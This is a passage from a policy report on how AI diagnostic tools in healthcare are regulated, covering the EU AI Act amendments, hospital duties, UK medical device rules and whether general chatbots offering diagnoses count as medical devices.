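The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies its amendments to the AI Act on the grounds that technical standards and national supervisory bodies arrived late, which made compliance harder than expected. It lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where another product law protects people equally well. It also replaces the duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI with a duty to support their learning. However, it allows hospitals with high-risk systems to use sensitive data such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary, to look for biased results, which helps them audit patient groups separately.

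The delay arguably matters more for hospitals than for manufacturers. The device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their devices, but many of a hospital's explicit duties come from Article 26. A hospital that waits until August 2028 to set up logs and name someone who can stop the system would leave its patients without those protections for almost two years.

### The United Kingdom

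The UK has no general AI law comparable to the EU's. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which classify software intended for diagnosis as a medical device. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor their devices more actively and report serious incidents to the agency. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Doctors and patients can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

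Much daily monitoring depends on each hospital's own safety procedures. Luis and colleagues describe current practice as mostly manual and reactive, with informal feedback, occasional audits and reports after something has gone wrong. They argue for independent monitoring because suppliers' measurements may miss local conditions and how staff use the software.

### General chatbots

A general chatbot can suggest a diagnosis from the same written case as a regulated product, but whether it is regulated as a medical device depends first on what its maker intends it to do. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was intended to support medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement helps keep a product outside the medical device rules even if many people use it to diagnose themselves.

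The US exemption for decision support applies only to tools for clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to patient software that meets the definition of a device. A chatbot advertised as a way to diagnose a rash at home would therefore probably be a device, while one offered as "health information" may not be, although both can give the same answer to the same question.

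People who want stricter rules point to this difference between stated purpose and actual use, and argue that a disclaimer does little for a patient who has already received a confident answer. ECRI's warning about unregulated chatbots and Adam Mahdi's call for tests with real users, both described earlier, support their case.

Supporters of lighter rules worry about losing useful tools. Covington reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that the law did not require and held back innovation. That dispute concerned software for clinicians, but a similar argument applies to chatbots. Nobody could validate a general-purpose model for every disease, so a strict rule might lead companies to block health questions altogether.

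A rule could instead depend on what the product does. A chatbot that explains what a D-dimer test measures would remain unregulated, while one that collects symptoms and names a likely disease would have to meet a standard for missed emergencies and report serious harm. The two would be hard to separate, since a conversation can move from explanation to diagnosis in a single message. But companies already measure how many users ask about health, so they could also measure how their systems respond to those questions.

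Hospitals have a more immediate problem when staff use a general chatbot for diagnosis, because no manufacturer has tested it or has to monitor it for that purpose. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, an organisation that gives a general AI system a new, high-risk purpose can become responsible for the supplier's duties. A hospital that formally adopts a chatbot as a diagnostic tool could then have to do the testing, documentation and monitoring itself.
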